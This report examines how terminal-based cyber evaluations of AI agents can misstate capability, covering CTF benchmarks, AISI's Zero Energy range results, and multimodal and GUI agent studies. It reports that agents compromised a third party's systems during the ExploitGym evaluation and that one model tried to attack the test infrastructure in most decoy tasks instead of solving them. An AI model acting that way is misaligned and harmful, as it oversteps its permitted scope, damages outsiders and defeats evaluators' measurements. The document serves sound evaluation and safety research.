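# Limits of terminal-based cyber evaluations for AI agents that use images, video and physical devices

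## How terminal-based cyber evaluations work

A cyber evaluation of an AI system measures how well the system can find and exploit weaknesses in computers. AI companies, universities and government institutes run these tests to learn what an attacker could do with a new model, and some companies use the results to decide when and to whom they release it. The system being tested is an agent, which is a language model that works in a loop. It proposes a step, receives the result and proposes the next step until it finishes or reaches a set limit.

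Most of these tests are terminal-based, meaning that the agent types commands into a shell, or command line, and reads the text that the computer returns. This suits cybersecurity work because source code and logs are already text, standard tools turn network traffic into text, and human security testers do much of their own work in a shell.

Frontier models can do more than work in a terminal. OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, claiming that it led in computer use, browsing and cybersecurity. Multimodal agents, whose models take images, audio or video alongside text, can work from a screenshot, a photograph or a camera feed, and some can control machines. A shell-only test exercises these abilities indirectly or not at all. Its scores could therefore be too low, too high or about right, depending on how the test runs.

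### One task, from prompt to flag

In a harmless, beginner-level task, a tester puts a file called note.txt on an isolated Linux machine. The file contains one line, synt{cncre_obng}. In a written prompt, the tester tells the agent that the file hides a string of the form flag{...} and that the agent should submit it.

The model only turns text into more text, so it cannot open the file itself. The harness, which is the software around the model, handles everything else. It controls what the model sees, which tools it has and how long it may run. The harness sends the model the prompt and a description of one tool, the shell. The model replies with a command that lists the files in the directory. The harness runs the command and returns the output, a single file name. The model then sends a command to print the file's contents and gets the scrambled line. The braces are in the right place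 and "synt" has as many letters as "flag", so a simple letter substitution is likely. The model sends a command that moves each letter thirteen places along the alphabet, and the shell prints flag{paper_boat}. The model submits that string, a checker compares it with the stored answer, and the run scores 1.

This is a capture-the-flag (CTF) task, a security exercise that the solver completes by recovering a hidden string called the flag. The AI Security Institute (AISI), a research body inside the British government, describes harder versions in which the model must find and exploit a weakness in a target system before it can reach the flag. The model then works on a web server or a compiled program instead of a text file, but the loop is the same.

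The checker examines very little, so a lucky guess scores 1, and so does an answer that the agent read after breaking into the testing equipment. A flag count alone would not distinguish either from a real solution. Something like this break-in has happened on a large scale. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) refers to agents that compromised a third party's systems while running a cyber evaluation called ExploitGym. OpenAI then built decoy tests from the hardest ExploitGym tasks to see whether a model would attack the surrounding infrastructure instead of solving its task. GPT-5.6 Sol, an older OpenAI model, tried to do so in 56% of them with production safeguards off, and Astra never did.

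### The loop and the score

InterCode, the research framework behind the benchmark InterCode-CTF, treats an interactive coding test like the run above as a partially observable Markov decision process, in which an actor sees only part of a situation and changes it step by step. The state sₜ is every file and running program on the test machine at step t. The model receives only an observation oₜ = O(sₜ), which in the example is whatever the shell printed. It then picks an action aₜ from the set A of permitted actions, here the commands the shell accepts, and the machine moves to a new state sₜ₊₁. At the end, a reward function returns 1 if the submitted string matches the flag and 0 if it does not.

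The model chooses the actions. It does not choose O, the function that turns states into observations, or A. Both belong to the harness, as does the budget of steps, time or tokens (the word fragments in which models read and write). So a benchmark score is a function of three things:

Score(M, H, D) = (1/n) · [p(M, H, d₁) + p(M, H, d₂) + … + p(M, H, dₙ)]

Here M is the model, H the harness, D the set of n tasks, and p(M, H, d) the probability that M solves task d using H. Testers estimate each p by running the task several times and counting successes. Published results show that the harness and the tasks matter about as much as the model, though people quote the result as a property of the model.

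For the harness the clearest evidence comes from the AI Security Institute's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, which compared seven models at different token budgets. Raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%, with no plateau in sight and no technical skill needed from the person running the model. The model did not change, and neither did the tasks. For the task set, GPT-6 Astra itself supplies the contrast. OpenAI gives it 100% on ExploitBench, a test of building attacks from known flaws, while on ExploitGym it scored 42.4%, according to The Insider's *OpenAI выпустила ИИ-модель для кибербезопасности GPT-6 Cyber*, a Russian report on a sister model. (The harnesses behind the two figures may differ as well, so the comparison is not clean.)

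Evaluators give plenty of attention to budget and tool choice but less to O and A, which are easy to take for granted in a terminal-based test. *Dynamic Cyber Ranges (2026)* is unusually explicit about them. Its attacking agent cycles through observing, planning and acting from one machine, on which it has full administrator rights. The machine runs Kali Linux, a version of Linux that comes with security tools installed. The agent receives the network address of its entry point and, where needed, login details for its own machine, but no map or diagram of the target's interior. Leaving out the diagram is sensible if the purpose is to see whether the agent can discover the network unaided. However, the result then doesn't measure whether the agent can read a diagram, which a real intruder might well have to do.

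### Three sources of a coverage gap

A coverage gap is a capability or weakness that matters for risk but that no task in the test could reveal. In the score function, such gaps can come from D or H. D may leave out a situation, while H may prevent the model from perceiving something or taking an action. This three-part division is the report's own.

A situation is missing from a benchmark when nothing in the task set D resembles it. For example, if every task hides its flag in text, the score does not include the probability that the model could read a flag off a photographed sticky note. Improving the harness or running the test a thousand more times does not fix this. The error could go in either direction, because the model may be better at the missing task than at the tasks in D, or much worse. Evaluators can only extrapolate from the tasks they have.

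Even when a task includes an image, the harness may prevent the model from perceiving it. Suppose the tester photographs a handwritten flag and saves the picture as note.jpg, but the harness passes only text to the model. This disables native perception, meaning the model's direct intake of an image or sound. Now consider two versions of the task with different photographs and therefore different flags. If everything the model sees is identical in both, its chance of submitting any given string is also the same in both, so its chances of success in the two versions cannot add up to more than 1. Greater skill cannot overcome this limit, because it comes from the information that reaches the model.

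In practice, the agent can usually get some information from a picture, because the picture is a file that shell programs can process. For example, the agent can run a text-recognition program on a photograph and read the output. This takes extra steps and loses detail, so the score reflects the workaround as well as the model. The agent cannot get any information about a scene that the shell cannot access, such as one filmed by a camera that is not connected to the test machine.

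An action is missing when the model can see what to do but has no means of doing it. For example, a flag might appear only after someone drags a slider in a window. If no sequence of permitted commands can move the slider, every model's chance of success is zero. Such a task produces a floor effect, in which scores are so close to zero that the test cannot show differences between models. There is often a workaround, since a command can sometimes send the server the same request that the window would have sent. Testers can also keep the task and change the harness, as HackWorld does when it reuses CTF tasks for agents that work through a graphical interface.

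A restricted harness can understate or overstate what a model can do. With an ideal agent it could only understate, because such an agent would ignore any extra image or tool that did not help. Real models can do worse with the extras, since images use up budget and tools can be misused, so the direction of the error has to be found by experiment. One common cause of overstatement in text-only tests is that the tester looks at the photograph and types out a clean description for the model. A person has then done the perceiving, and the model gets credit for the whole task after doing only part of it.

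### What the standard benchmarks put in front of an agent

The CTF benchmarks take their tasks from competitions written for humans. InterCode-CTF has 100 tasks from picoCTF, a contest for school pupils. NYU CTF Bench has 200 from CSAW, New York University's student competitions. Cybench, which a Stanford group released in 2024, has 40 from four professional-level competitions.

A Cybench run begins with a written description and, for many tasks, some starter files. The agent works in a Kali Linux container, an isolated environment on the host computer, and some tasks add a server that it can reach over a network. At each turn, the model writes a command, and the harness runs it and returns the printed output. Cybench also breaks tasks into subtasks to record partial progress. It rates difficulty by the time the fastest human team needed in the original competition, which ranges from two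 minutes to almost 25 hours. This measure is useful, but on tasks with a visual element, the human time and the agent's result don't reflect quite the same work, because the human teams could look at a screen and use a browser, while the agent works through a shell.

Some CTF tasks have a visual element. Forensics, a common category, asks the solver to recover hidden evidence from files, which may be images or recordings. These tasks can still run in a container because an image is just another file. Puzzles that need a live browser session or a physical device are harder to include, and benchmark builders may have to leave them out. Checking the selection rules before the score therefore helps readers see what the benchmark doesn't test, because they can count the tasks excluded for requiring images, a browser or a device.

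CyberGym, from a group at the University of California, Berkeley, tests agents on 1,507 real vulnerabilities from 188 open-source projects and does not use flags. The agent receives the source code from before the repair and a short description of the flaw, and must produce an input that triggers it. The grader runs the old and repaired versions on this input, and the agent succeeds if only the old version crashes. This is closer to real security research than a puzzle is, and harder to pass by luck. The agent works from code and a text description and produces a file, so the task requires no visual perception. A high CyberGym score is good evidence of skill in vulnerability research, and the benchmark does not need to measure perception for that purpose.

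### From single tasks to ranges

CTF tasks test skills one at a time, but an intrusion requires many skills in sequence, and an early mistake can make later steps fail. A cyber range is a simulated network in which an agent must chain many attack steps. AISI has made ranges the centre of its cyber testing.

AISI's best-known range, The Last Ones, imitates a 32-step attack on a corporate network. (AISI's paper also covers a shorter industrial range.) Counting completed steps measures progress more finely than a pass or fail score. With a budget of 10 million tokens, GPT-4o, from August 2024, completed 1.7 steps on average, and Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, completed 9.8. The best single run reached 22 steps, but some steps take longer than others. AISI estimated that a human expert would need roughly 6 hours for those 22 steps and 14 hours for the whole attack, so the run completed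 69% of the steps but about 43% of the work.

In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish the range, according to Computing's *Claude Mythos Preview shows “unprecedented” attack capability, warns AI Safety Institute*. In later results reported in the news item *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*, the first version of Mythos Preview finished the range in three of ten runs, a newer version in six and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in three. With ten runs each, the difference between three and six could easily be luck.

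Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Security Institute Advocates Security Best Practices After Mythos Test* quotes AISI's warning that its ranges lacked active defenders and defensive tooling, and that models were not penalized for actions that would set off an alarm. AISI could therefore say only that a successful model can attack small, weakly defended networks to which it already has access. AISI said it would build harder ranges.

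### Zero Energy

The hardest range so far is Zero Energy, for which the AI Security Institute (AISI) published results on 1 December 2026. According to the abstract of AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), it tests whether a model can, unaided, find and exploit a way through a company network that has no planted route and whose design security reviewers have checked. Earlier AISI ranges had a weak path built in. Zero Energy took five months to build, with the security firm SpecterOps as a partner, according to Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026). The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), Britain's cyber defence agency, reviewed the design.

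Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* describes the set-up in most detail. The network belongs to a fictional firm that does sensitive commercial research. It has three separate domains of accounts and permissions, for corporate business, management and research, with single sign-on, protected internal traffic and automated security software on the machines. The agent starts on a Kali Linux machine with a network connection and no login for the firm's systems. It is told to recover one string, the stored and scrambled form of the research domain's administrator password, and gets no hints. This test is larger than the note.txt one but works the same way. The agent reads text and issues commands, and a checker compares the string it returns with the correct one.

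GPT-6.2 Astra recovered the string in all 12 runs. GPT-6 Astra recovered it in all 11 runs that it finished, and an infrastructure fault ended a twelfth. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The median run of GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours, used 73.1 million tokens and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. The fastest run overall took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. AISI also reported that the models formed hypotheses, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools, which it had not seen in its ranges before.

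Twelve successes in twelve runs against the same network is strong evidence that the model is reliable on that network. A model with a true success rate below about 78% would succeed twelve times in a row less than one time in twenty. But n in the score function is still 1, because only one network was tested, and repeating the runs doesn't show how the model would do on a second network with different weaknesses.

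AISI lists many caveats, most of which describe ways the range was easier than intended or easier than a real network. AISI tested the models with their cyber safeguards off. No security team watched the network or responded to alarms. A Windows feature that protects stored credentials was off for technical reasons, and the software dated from before September 2026. The network was small and ran on the firm's own premises, without real users or the cloud services that most organisations use.

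The most serious caveat is that a misconfigured router in the range let the models reach protected internal services from the start, without first breaking into the firm's outward-facing machines. Mathur, in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, quotes AISI's description of this as "a position of assumed compromise". Headlines about a model that broke into the network are therefore overstated. The result shows what the models can do when they have network access to internal services but no credentials, and doesn't show how they would have gained that access.

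AISI noted that a better harness, a larger budget or human guidance could have improved the results, and Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* quotes AISI's belief that the models' capabilities "likely exceed" what it had shown. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* quotes the NCSC's Peter Haigh as saying that the test does not prove AI can reliably compromise any hardened organisation and offers no evidence that a model could evade a capable security team. He still thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some share of British company networks on their own.

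None of the caveats reported by Help Net Security mentions images, sound or physical equipment. The closest is the absence of real users, which means the agent has nobody to deceive by email or telephone. This is a large gap in the test scenarios because many intrusions begin by deceiving someone.

### Old tests at their ceiling

Zero Energy exists because older tests could no longer distinguish between models. OpenAI reported that scores on its capture-the-flag tasks rose from 27% in August 2025 to 76% in November 2025. GPT-5.5 then reached 96.3% in spring 2026, according to Axios' *Future of Cybersecurity*, which cited OpenAI's documentation of the model. When scores are this close to the maximum, further gains in ability hardly show, a problem known as a ceiling effect.

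A model can also get a perfect score by remembering solutions from its training data. OpenAI worried that this had contributed to Astra's 100% on ExploitBench, so it assembled 20 flaws disclosed more recently in V8, the component that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. Astra again beat GPT-5.6 Sol by a wide margin. It also found and used two flaws that nobody had reported, so it could not have learned them from its training data.

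Some evaluations have not saturated. In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the outside evaluator Irregular reports that the model earned full marks on two older groups of tasks and 52% on tasks about evading detection, but had no success against fully hardened targets. One of Irregular's three suites tests the model against current off-the-shelf software and hardware with no planted flaw, so its tasks do include devices, at least as targets. On ExploitGym, even GPT-6 Cyber, OpenAI's specialised security model of November 2026, scored only 48.5%.

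Test builders keep underestimating the models. AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve Zero Energy. CursDeGuvernare's Romanian report *2 modele OpenAI au compromis autonom „Zero Energy”* relays AISI's admission that progress had outrun its forecasts even though it kept raising them through the year. Mathur reports that the next version of Zero Energy will be harder, with stronger network isolation and two starting positions, one outside the network and one inside. These changes will close the hole left by the router error, but they will not expand what the agent perceives or how it acts. A test can keep getting harder in this way indefinitely without expanding either.

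### What rests on the scores

Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company's rulebook for dangerous capabilities, cyber scores help determine which safeguards a model needs. The framework has two thresholds, High and Critical. OpenAI does not deploy a model that reaches High until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk of severe harm. A model that reaches Critical also needs such safeguards during development, even if OpenAI does not plan to release it. The second rule matters because a capable model can do damage inside the company's own training systems.

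In August 2026 OpenAI said that it could not rule out the Critical level for Astra. None of its earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, had been rated above High. On 1 September it rated Astra Critical in cybersecurity, the first model to receive that rating. By then it had delayed parts of the model's development and release, and it initially limited the most advanced cyber functions to a small group of testers. GPT-6.2 Astra later received the same rating, and Constantin reports that AISI thinks the Zero Energy results support the rating for both models.

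Under the definition in *Path to Astra*, a model is Critical if it can find and develop working zero-day exploits (attacks on flaws that the software's makers do not yet know about) "of all severity levels in many hardened real-world critical systems" without human intervention. A model is also Critical if it can devise and carry out novel attacks from start to finish against hardened targets, given only a high-level goal.

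Neither of the Critical conditions mentions perception or physical action, but neither excludes them, because the conditions specify an outcome and not the means. A hardened target could be a building's door controllers, and a novel attack could begin with a photograph. OpenAI's description of High comes closer to the physical world, since it includes help with "industrial intrusion operations aimed at real-world effects". The Critical conditions have no equivalent phrase.

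The evidence for the rating covered less than the definition does. *Path to Astra* cites automated benchmarks and expert-led assessments, and its examples all involve software: ExploitBench, the recent V8 flaws, a chain of exploits that escaped a hardened browser, and another that gave an ordinary user full control of a hardened operating system. It describes no test in which the model worked from images or operated equipment.

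This hardly matters for Astra, because a model that meets either condition through a shell is rated Critical, and further tests with cameras or robots could not raise that rating. It matters mainly for models that stay below the threshold. A low score on a terminal-based test shows only that the model did not meet the condition using text and commands. The model might still meet it using a screen or a physical device, which the definition, read literally, also covers.

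Coverage also matters for the safeguards that follow a rating. OpenAI reports that when testers tried to persuade the model to give forbidden cyber assistance, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI does not break the results down by type of input, so it is unclear whether Astra refuses requests sent as images as often as those sent as plain text.

The definition may change. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI was rewriting the framework in August 2026, after the ExploitGym incident.

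## Reading images, audio and video through a shell

The better an agent can use command-line programs to make up for its missing native perception, the less a text-only harness understates the model's abilities. In 2026, several groups measured how well agents do this, but on media and web tasks rather than hacking.

### From a recording to text

Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sandboxed Coding Agents are Competitive Omni-modal Task Solvers*, distinguish models with native perception from shell agents by where the processing happens. A model with native perception takes the whole file into its context, the material it can work on at once. A shell agent receives only the file's location, so it has to choose what to extract, run a tool, read the output and decide whether that was enough.

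With a video, the agent typically starts with ffprobe, a program that prints the length, the format and the number of picture and sound tracks. It then uses a companion program, ffmpeg, to save still frames and separate the soundtrack. Text recognition extracts any writing from the frames, and a speech recogniser such as Whisper transcribes the soundtrack. For anything else, the agent can write a short script that calculates signal statistics, such as the loudness in each second or how much the picture changes between frames. If the harness accepts images, the model can also view the frames directly.

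In one run that Chen and colleagues traced, the agent had to find the distance between a place on a photographed campus sign and another named in an audio file. It viewed the photograph and identified Baylor University. Its first speech recogniser returned nothing intelligible. The agent then searched YouTube for the recording, which the annotators marked as a rule violation. It also installed Whisper, which produced the name of a gym in Plano, Texas. The final answer, 169 km, was correct, but the run took more than 40 steps.

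Each conversion loses information, and extracting frames from a video loses whatever happens between them. If an agent saves one frame every g seconds, an event that lasts d seconds, where d is less than g, appears in a frame with probability d/g. *WebArena-Pro* (Kerboua, Pesaran Zadeh and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that had to say whether a video about electronics showed any soldering. The transcript never mentioned it. The agent extracted ten frames, about 16 seconds apart, and two of them happened to show a soldering iron. At that spacing, a single three-second shot would have had about a one-in-five chance of appearing in a frame.

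Text recognition keeps characters but drops most of what surrounds them, such as the colour of a warning light next to a label. A transcript leaves out tone of voice, background noise and often the speaker's identity. *When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts* (2026), which describes a video-editing agent with tools of this kind, warns that transcripts can drop words, so an empty transcript does not prove that nobody spoke. The agent's audio tool also detects musical beats, which the paper treats only as candidates. Signal statistics can show that something loud happened at 41 seconds, but not what it was.

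The agent can reduce these losses by going back to the file for more. If it spots something odd in one frame, it can extract fifty more from the seconds around it. This takes time and tokens, so the size of the handicap depends heavily on the agent's budget.

### One model, several harnesses

*MMTB* (Heo, Kim and colleagues, May 2026) reports the cleanest comparison so far. Its benchmark, MultiMedia-TerminalBench, has 105 tasks with 536 media files. Most of the tasks copy jobs from the freelance sites Upwork and Fiverr, such as repairing subtitles, picking the best of several musical takes or listing the decisions in a recorded meeting. The median task has 80 seconds of sound and video. The agent gets a written instruction and a folder of files, and has ten minutes to save its answer in a specified place. The answer might be a timestamp, a table or an edited clip. A checker then scores only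 the saved file, from 0 to 1, so the agent's reasoning and commands don't count. The task is solved if the score reaches that task's threshold.

The harnesses use the same command loop and files but differ in which media the model can open directly. An agent without a viewing or listening tool may still use ffmpeg, text recognition and speech recognition. In the score function, M and D stay the same and H changes. The table gives Heo and colleagues' results for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, with success rates converted into task counts.

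| Media the model can open directly | Success rate | Tasks solved (of 105) | Mean cost per task | Mean time per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (text only) | 0.124 | 13 | $0.77 | 538 s |
| Images | 0.105 | 11 | $2.06 | 544 s |
| Audio | 0.257 | 27 | $1.99 | 493 s |
| Video | 0.286 | 30 | $1.12 | 417 s |
| Images and audio | 0.333 | 35 | $1.74 | 460 s |
| Images and video | 0.333 | 35 | $1.28 | 434 s |
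| Images, audio and video | 0.371 | 39 | $1.23 | 442 s |

Full perception tripled the number of solved tasks, from 13 to 39. Heo and colleagues ran each combination of harness and model only once, but the gap is too large to be explained by luck. The text-only agent and the agent with full perception solved 8 of the same tasks. Another 31 were solved only with full perception, and 5 only by the text-only agent. If the two harnesses were equally good, a split this uneven would occur less than once in 50,000 tries.

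The results show that hearing or watching the material helps a great deal, but they can't show whether having all three tools is better than having two. Compared with images and audio, full perception gained 11 tasks and lost 7, for a net gain of 4. A fair coin tossed 18 times gives a split at least that uneven about half the time.

### Why images alone did not help

Adding images to the text-only harness took Gemini 3.1 Pro from 13 solved tasks to 11. This difference is noise. Even if the text-only agent had solved the same 11 tasks and two more, the two setups would differ on only two tasks, and both tasks would favor the same setup by chance half the time. Among the other models, GPT-5.2 went from 11 to 12, Qwen3.5-122B went from 11 to 10, and Gemini 2.5 Flash stayed at 7.

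The task mix explains much of why image access made no visible difference. On average, a task has 1.94 video files and 1.89 audio files but only 0.75 image files. Much of the evidence lies in speech, other sounds, movement or the exact moment when a sound and a picture coincide, and a still frame captures little of that. Viewing frames also takes time and money. The image harness cost almost three times as much per task as the text-only one and used an average of 544 of the 600 available seconds. Its prompt was also structured differently, so these two harnesses are less well matched than the other pairs.

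Images appeared useful once the model could also hear or watch the material. With images added, the number of tasks solved rose from 27 to 35 with the audio harness and from 30 to 35 with the video harness.

Extra tools can also lower an agent's score. The full harness hides tools for media types missing from the folder, so the model sees no listening tool if there is no separate audio file. When Heo and colleagues left all the tools visible, Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 34 tasks instead of 39, and Gemini 2.5 Flash solved 18 instead of 24. These gaps also come from single runs, but the failures they inspected show how extra tools can do harm. In one, the agent watched a video, cut the soundtrack into clips, listened to those as well, and ran out of time before writing the required file.

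### What the workaround costs

Heo and colleagues also compared costs on tasks that both harnesses solved. They counted only the few tasks in which the weaker harness lacked a medium the task needed and tried to recover it with command-line tools. On average, the workaround cost 4.12 times as much as native perception for the text-only harness (7 tasks), 1.63 times as much for the image harness (4 tasks), and 7.72 times as much for the harness with images and video but no audio (14 tasks).

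In the worst case, a task cost 26.48 times as much through the text-only shell as with native perception. If the text-only average is a plain mean of the seven ratios, that task accounts for nearly all of it, and the other six cost only about 0.4 times as much through the shell on average. That would fit the table, where the text-only harness has the lowest mean cost. The figures therefore show that conversion through a text-only shell can occasionally be very expensive, even when it works, but not that it is usually more expensive than native perception.

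Time may matter more than money when an agent processes media through a shell. Heo and colleagues tested Codex CLI, OpenAI's command-line agent, with GPT-5.2. It could view images but not play audio or video, and it solved 17 tasks. Of its 88 failures, 39% were timeouts while it was setting up or running media tools. The agent with full perception more often failed by drawing the wrong conclusion from evidence it had, which accounted for 47% of its 66 failures.

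Nobody has published results for this benchmark with a longer limit, though Heo and colleagues expect that some of the timeouts would disappear. This is a large caveat for cyber tests, because five minutes spent installing a speech recogniser ruins a ten-minute task but hardly matters on Zero Energy, where GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took more than 15 hours. More time would not recover lost information, such as the sound of a voice that a transcript leaves out.

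The choice of tasks also widens the gap. Heo, Kim and colleagues explain on the *MultiMedia-TerminalBench* project page that they scoped the tasks so that a typical chain of command-line conversions could not reach the answer. During construction they also checked for tasks that baseline agents solved easily. This makes sense for a benchmark of perception, but it means the tripling was measured on tasks chosen to need perception. It isn't an estimate for media files in general, let alone for those an intruder finds on a company server.

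Even on these tasks, Codex CLI, working through a shell, solved 6 that Gemini 3.1 Pro with full perception did not. One asked for the text of a photographed page, where text recognition was enough. Gemini solved 28 that Codex CLI did not, including one that required matching the speech of a screen reader, a program that reads a display aloud, to the item currently highlighted on the screen. The two systems use different models, so the counts don't isolate the effect of perception, but the examples suggest that conversion works when the evidence survives as text or numbers and works poorly when the answer depends on matching sounds to images.

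### Where the shell keeps up

Chen and colleagues judged the shell more favourably. They compared coding agents that received text and images, but had no direct access to sound or video, with models that take in all four. On OmniGAIA, a benchmark of questions that combine media with factual research, GPT-5.4 at its highest reasoning setting scored 75.0%, compared with 66.1% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, which took in the media directly. But on LVOmniBench, which uses long recordings, Gemini scored 69% and GPT-5.4 at best 58%. The strongest shell agent on that benchmark, a smaller open model that Chen and colleagues had trained for such tasks, scored 60%.

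The comparison uses different models, so stronger reasoning could mask the effect of weaker perception. Chen and colleagues also tested GPT-5.4 with and without image access, keeping the rest of the set-up the same, which avoids this problem. Its OmniGAIA score hardly changed (61.4% with images, 64.4% without). Without images, its score fell from 58% to 41% on LVOmniBench and from 27.2% to 19.0% on VideoZeroBench, another test that depends on seeing. Viewing images therefore matters when the answer is in the picture. Chen and colleagues conclude that many supposedly audiovisual questions can be answered from text or with shallow methods such as text recognition.

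Reasoning effort had an effect of similar size. With the same harness, GPT-5.4 scored 55.0% on OmniGAIA at its lowest reasoning setting and 75.0% at its highest. Adding written procedures distilled from logs of earlier runs raised its score at the second-highest setting from 61.4% to 76.7%. A shell agent's low score on a media task may therefore reflect poor use of the shell as much as an inability to perceive the media.

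WebArena-Pro, a benchmark of browser tasks from November 2026, adds a comparison that separates three conditions for one model. Kerboua and colleagues ran Gemini 3.1 Pro with no access to audio or video, with tools that return transcripts and frames, and with native listening and watching. They identified 43 tasks that no agent could solve from titles, thumbnails or other surrounding information. On these, the model solved 1 task with no access, 13 with transcripts and frames, and 15 with native perception. Claude Opus 5.5, a newer model from Anthropic, went from 6 to 21 when it got the transcript and frame tools. (Kerboua and colleagues did not test it with native audio or video.)

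The same Gemini model lost two-thirds of its successes on MultiMedia-TerminalBench when it had to rely on conversion, but only 2 tasks out of 15 on WebArena-Pro, which could be chance. Two differences between the benchmarks are the most likely explanation. WebArena-Pro supplies conversion as ready-made functions, so the agent does not have to install or repair anything, and it limits the agent to 50 browser actions instead of ten minutes. Its questions also tend to be coarser, for example whether a video shows soldering rather than when its sound and picture drift apart. Nobody has varied these factors separately, so their relative weight is unknown.

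### The missing security study

No security or forensics study appears to have used this design, which tests one model on one set of tasks with harnesses that differ only in perception. The closest evidence is indirect and mixed.

*Measuring and Augmenting Large Language Models for Solving Capture-the-Flag Challenges* (2025) presents an agent called CTFAgent and lists its lack of multimodal ability as a limitation. Some CTF categories depend on images, especially social engineering and open-source intelligence (investigation using public material). According to the paper, the agent also cannot use security tools with graphical interfaces. The paper does not measure how much these limitations affect the agent's performance.

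A shell seems better suited to forensics. *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (2026) reports that AI agents solved a larger share of forensics challenges than human competitors did, by about 10 percentage points. It suggests that this is because many of these challenges involve extracting and transforming evidence from files with simple, repeatable sequences of tools, which an agent can run much faster than a person. Converting media to text loses little of the information needed for this work. For example, the solution to a challenge with a damaged image file may be a string hidden in its bytes, so the agent doesn't need to see what the image depicts.

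Cyber harnesses can be more restrictive than those in the media studies. For its Cybench runs, *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) gave agents a shell, Python and a way to submit flags, but no separate tool for viewing images. Chen and colleagues let their agents search the web and download extra models, whereas an isolated test machine may allow neither. If an agent has no speech recogniser and cannot install one, it can do much less with recorded speech than the shell agents in these experiments. Evaluators could easily remove that difference by preinstalling the conversion tools.

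A rough calculation shows how much a shell-only harness could lower a published score. If a tenth of the tasks in a cyber benchmark depended on media, and native perception raised success on those tasks by 25 percentage points, as it did on MultiMedia-TerminalBench, the overall score would rise by 2.5 points. The one-tenth share is assumed, and the 25 points come from tasks chosen to be hard to do through a shell, so the real increase could well be smaller. For a benchmark almost entirely about code and network services, it would be close to zero.

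Models might also rank differently on a hacking benchmark if the evidence were recordings instead of text. *Claw-Eval* (Ye, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models on 300 office, media and dialogue tasks, 101 of them multimodal, and found that the rankings shifted substantially between groups of tasks.

Testers could measure the effect directly with current technology by running existing forensics tasks on one model, with and without tools for viewing and listening. They would preinstall conversion software and set a time limit of hours. They would need many tasks or many repeated runs, since the 105 tasks in MultiMedia-TerminalBench, run once each, were too few to establish a statistical difference between 35 and 39 successes.

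## Hacking tasks through a graphical interface

In the media experiments, the picture or recording was a file that the agent could process with command-line programs. Many targets instead have a graphical interface with buttons, menus and forms, and what it displays changes with every click. A computer-use agent views this interface through screenshots and operates it with a mouse and keyboard. If such agents can exploit weaknesses that a shell agent cannot reach, terminal-based scores are too low. HackWorld is the main benchmark that tests computer-use agents on hacking tasks, but its scores are too close to zero to show whether they can.

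### How a computer-use agent sees and clicks

The harness takes a screenshot and gives it to the model with the instructions. The model replies with an action such as click(300, 540), which means a click 300 pixels from the left edge and 540 from the top. The harness moves the mouse there, clicks and takes another screenshot. In the notation for terminal-based tests, the observation O(sₜ) is an image instead of printed text, and the action set A contains clicks, drags, scrolling and keystrokes instead of commands.

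HackWorld uses a screen of 1280 by 720 pixels with three colour values per pixel, so each observation is about 2.8 million numbers. The model has to find the right button in the image, name a point on it, and then work out whether the click did anything. *The Agent Use of Agent Beings* (2026), a theoretical paper on agents, points out that checking the result is easier in a shell, because many commands return an exit code, a number that indicates whether they succeeded. After a click, the agent can only judge from the next image. The paper also notes that shell commands are more consequential and harder to undo.

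Harnesses can help the model by supplying the accessibility tree, a text outline of a window's buttons, links and fields that screen readers for blind users also rely on. They can also use Set-of-Marks, a method that divides the screenshot into regions and prints a number on each, so the model can refer to a region by its number.

### HackWorld

*HackWorld* (Ren, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) tests computer-use agents on 36 web challenges, in which they must exploit a flaw in a website to find a flag. The challenges come from the terminal-based benchmarks NYU CTF Bench (26), Cybench (8) and InterCode-CTF (2). The paper first appeared in October 2025, and a revised version followed in 2026 at ICLR, a machine-learning conference.

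Each challenge runs in its own container. The agent uses a Kali Linux desktop with the target page already open in Firefox and two security programs open behind it. The prompt tells the agent to use the installed security tools and to prefer their graphical versions. The agent has 30 steps in the main experiment. The checker accepts a flag that is up to five characters off, because agents may misread text on a screen.

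The agents received a plain screenshot, a screenshot with the accessibility tree, or a screenshot with numbered marks. Each cell in the table shows the number of challenges solved out of 36, converted from the published percentages.

| Model | Screenshot | With accessibility tree | With numbered marks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 0 | 0 | 0 |
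| Claude 4 Opus | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| All six (of 216) | 7 | 7 | 6 |

The best result was 4 of 36 challenges. Allowing more steps may have helped a little. In the first version of the paper, Ren and colleagues report that Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved 4 challenges with a limit of 15 steps, 4 with 50 and 6 with 100. The conference version omits this comparison.

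### Is perception the bottleneck?

Extra help with seeing did not raise the scores, so Ren and colleagues conclude that the problem is planning, reasoning and poor use of tools rather than vision. They may well be right, but the experiment would probably not have shown otherwise even if they were wrong.

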